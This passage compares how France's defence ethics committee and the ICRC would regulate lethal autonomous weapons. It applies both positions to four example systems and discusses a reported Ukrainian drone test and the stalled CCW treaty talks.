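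But the committee defines these weapons narrowly, as systems that could change their own mission framework or rules for engaging targets without a human command assessing the situation. It accepts what it calls *systèmes d'armes létaux intégrant de l'autonomie* (SALIA), lethal weapons that integrate some autonomy. Commanders may even let such a system identify and engage targets, as long as they have assessed the situation, set the limits and remain responsible. Many weapons that are autonomous under the ICRC's definition would therefore count as only partly autonomous in France.

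The ICRC takes a different position. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), it calls for an international instrument that would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has wanted to prohibit weapons that are too unpredictable and weapons that target people. For the others it wants limits set before launch, use only where civilians are absent, and supervision by someone who can intervene in time. The table applies both positions to four examples. The results are inferences, as neither body has ruled on these cases.

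| Weapon | French committee | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while the crew supervises | Acceptable | Acceptable within limits |
| Munition that searches for warships in a set area of open sea | Acceptable if a commander sets the limits | Acceptable within limits |
| Drones that search for enemy soldiers in an area a commander has chosen | Possibly acceptable | Prohibited |
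| Weapon that can rewrite its own rules for choosing targets | Rejected | Prohibited as unpredictable |

The disagreement is in the third row, and a case of this kind has now been reported. De Roucy Rochegonde (2026), writing for the French institute Ifri, reports that in June 2026 a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, disclosed a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier in which fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers. A French lawyer would want to know who set the area and the rules of engagement. The ICRC would object simply because the systems selected human targets.

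The ICRC's position seems better on the narrow question of compliance. Recognising surrender, injury or a civilian's participation in the fighting is the hardest task for a machine, and it gets no easier when a commander confines the weapon to a set area. The French position is better at identifying who is responsible, but it rejects a weapon that few generals would want, since one that doesn't follow orders is of little use to an army. However, a ban on targeting people would also cover drones defending an isolated post where no civilian has been for months, even though that use might satisfy all three rules.

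French policy does not appear to have changed in substance since 2021. The École de guerre économique report, from 2025–26, still describes France as refusing fully autonomous weapons and accepting partly autonomous ones under strict conditions. The report is student work, not a ministerial text, but it matches France's position in Geneva. There, in 2022, France joined Germany and several other European states in proposing to outlaw autonomous weapons wholly outside human control and regulate the rest. The National Assembly's proposed resolution would not by itself change this policy, because such resolutions do not bind the government.

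Any such treaty now looks some way off. States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the Geneva talks take place, held a review conference in November 2026, the deadline they had given their expert group. According to press reports, they agreed only to prepare a text by 2028, and it may not be binding. Three months earlier, the ICRC had called binding rules indispensable and within reach. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside it, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties.
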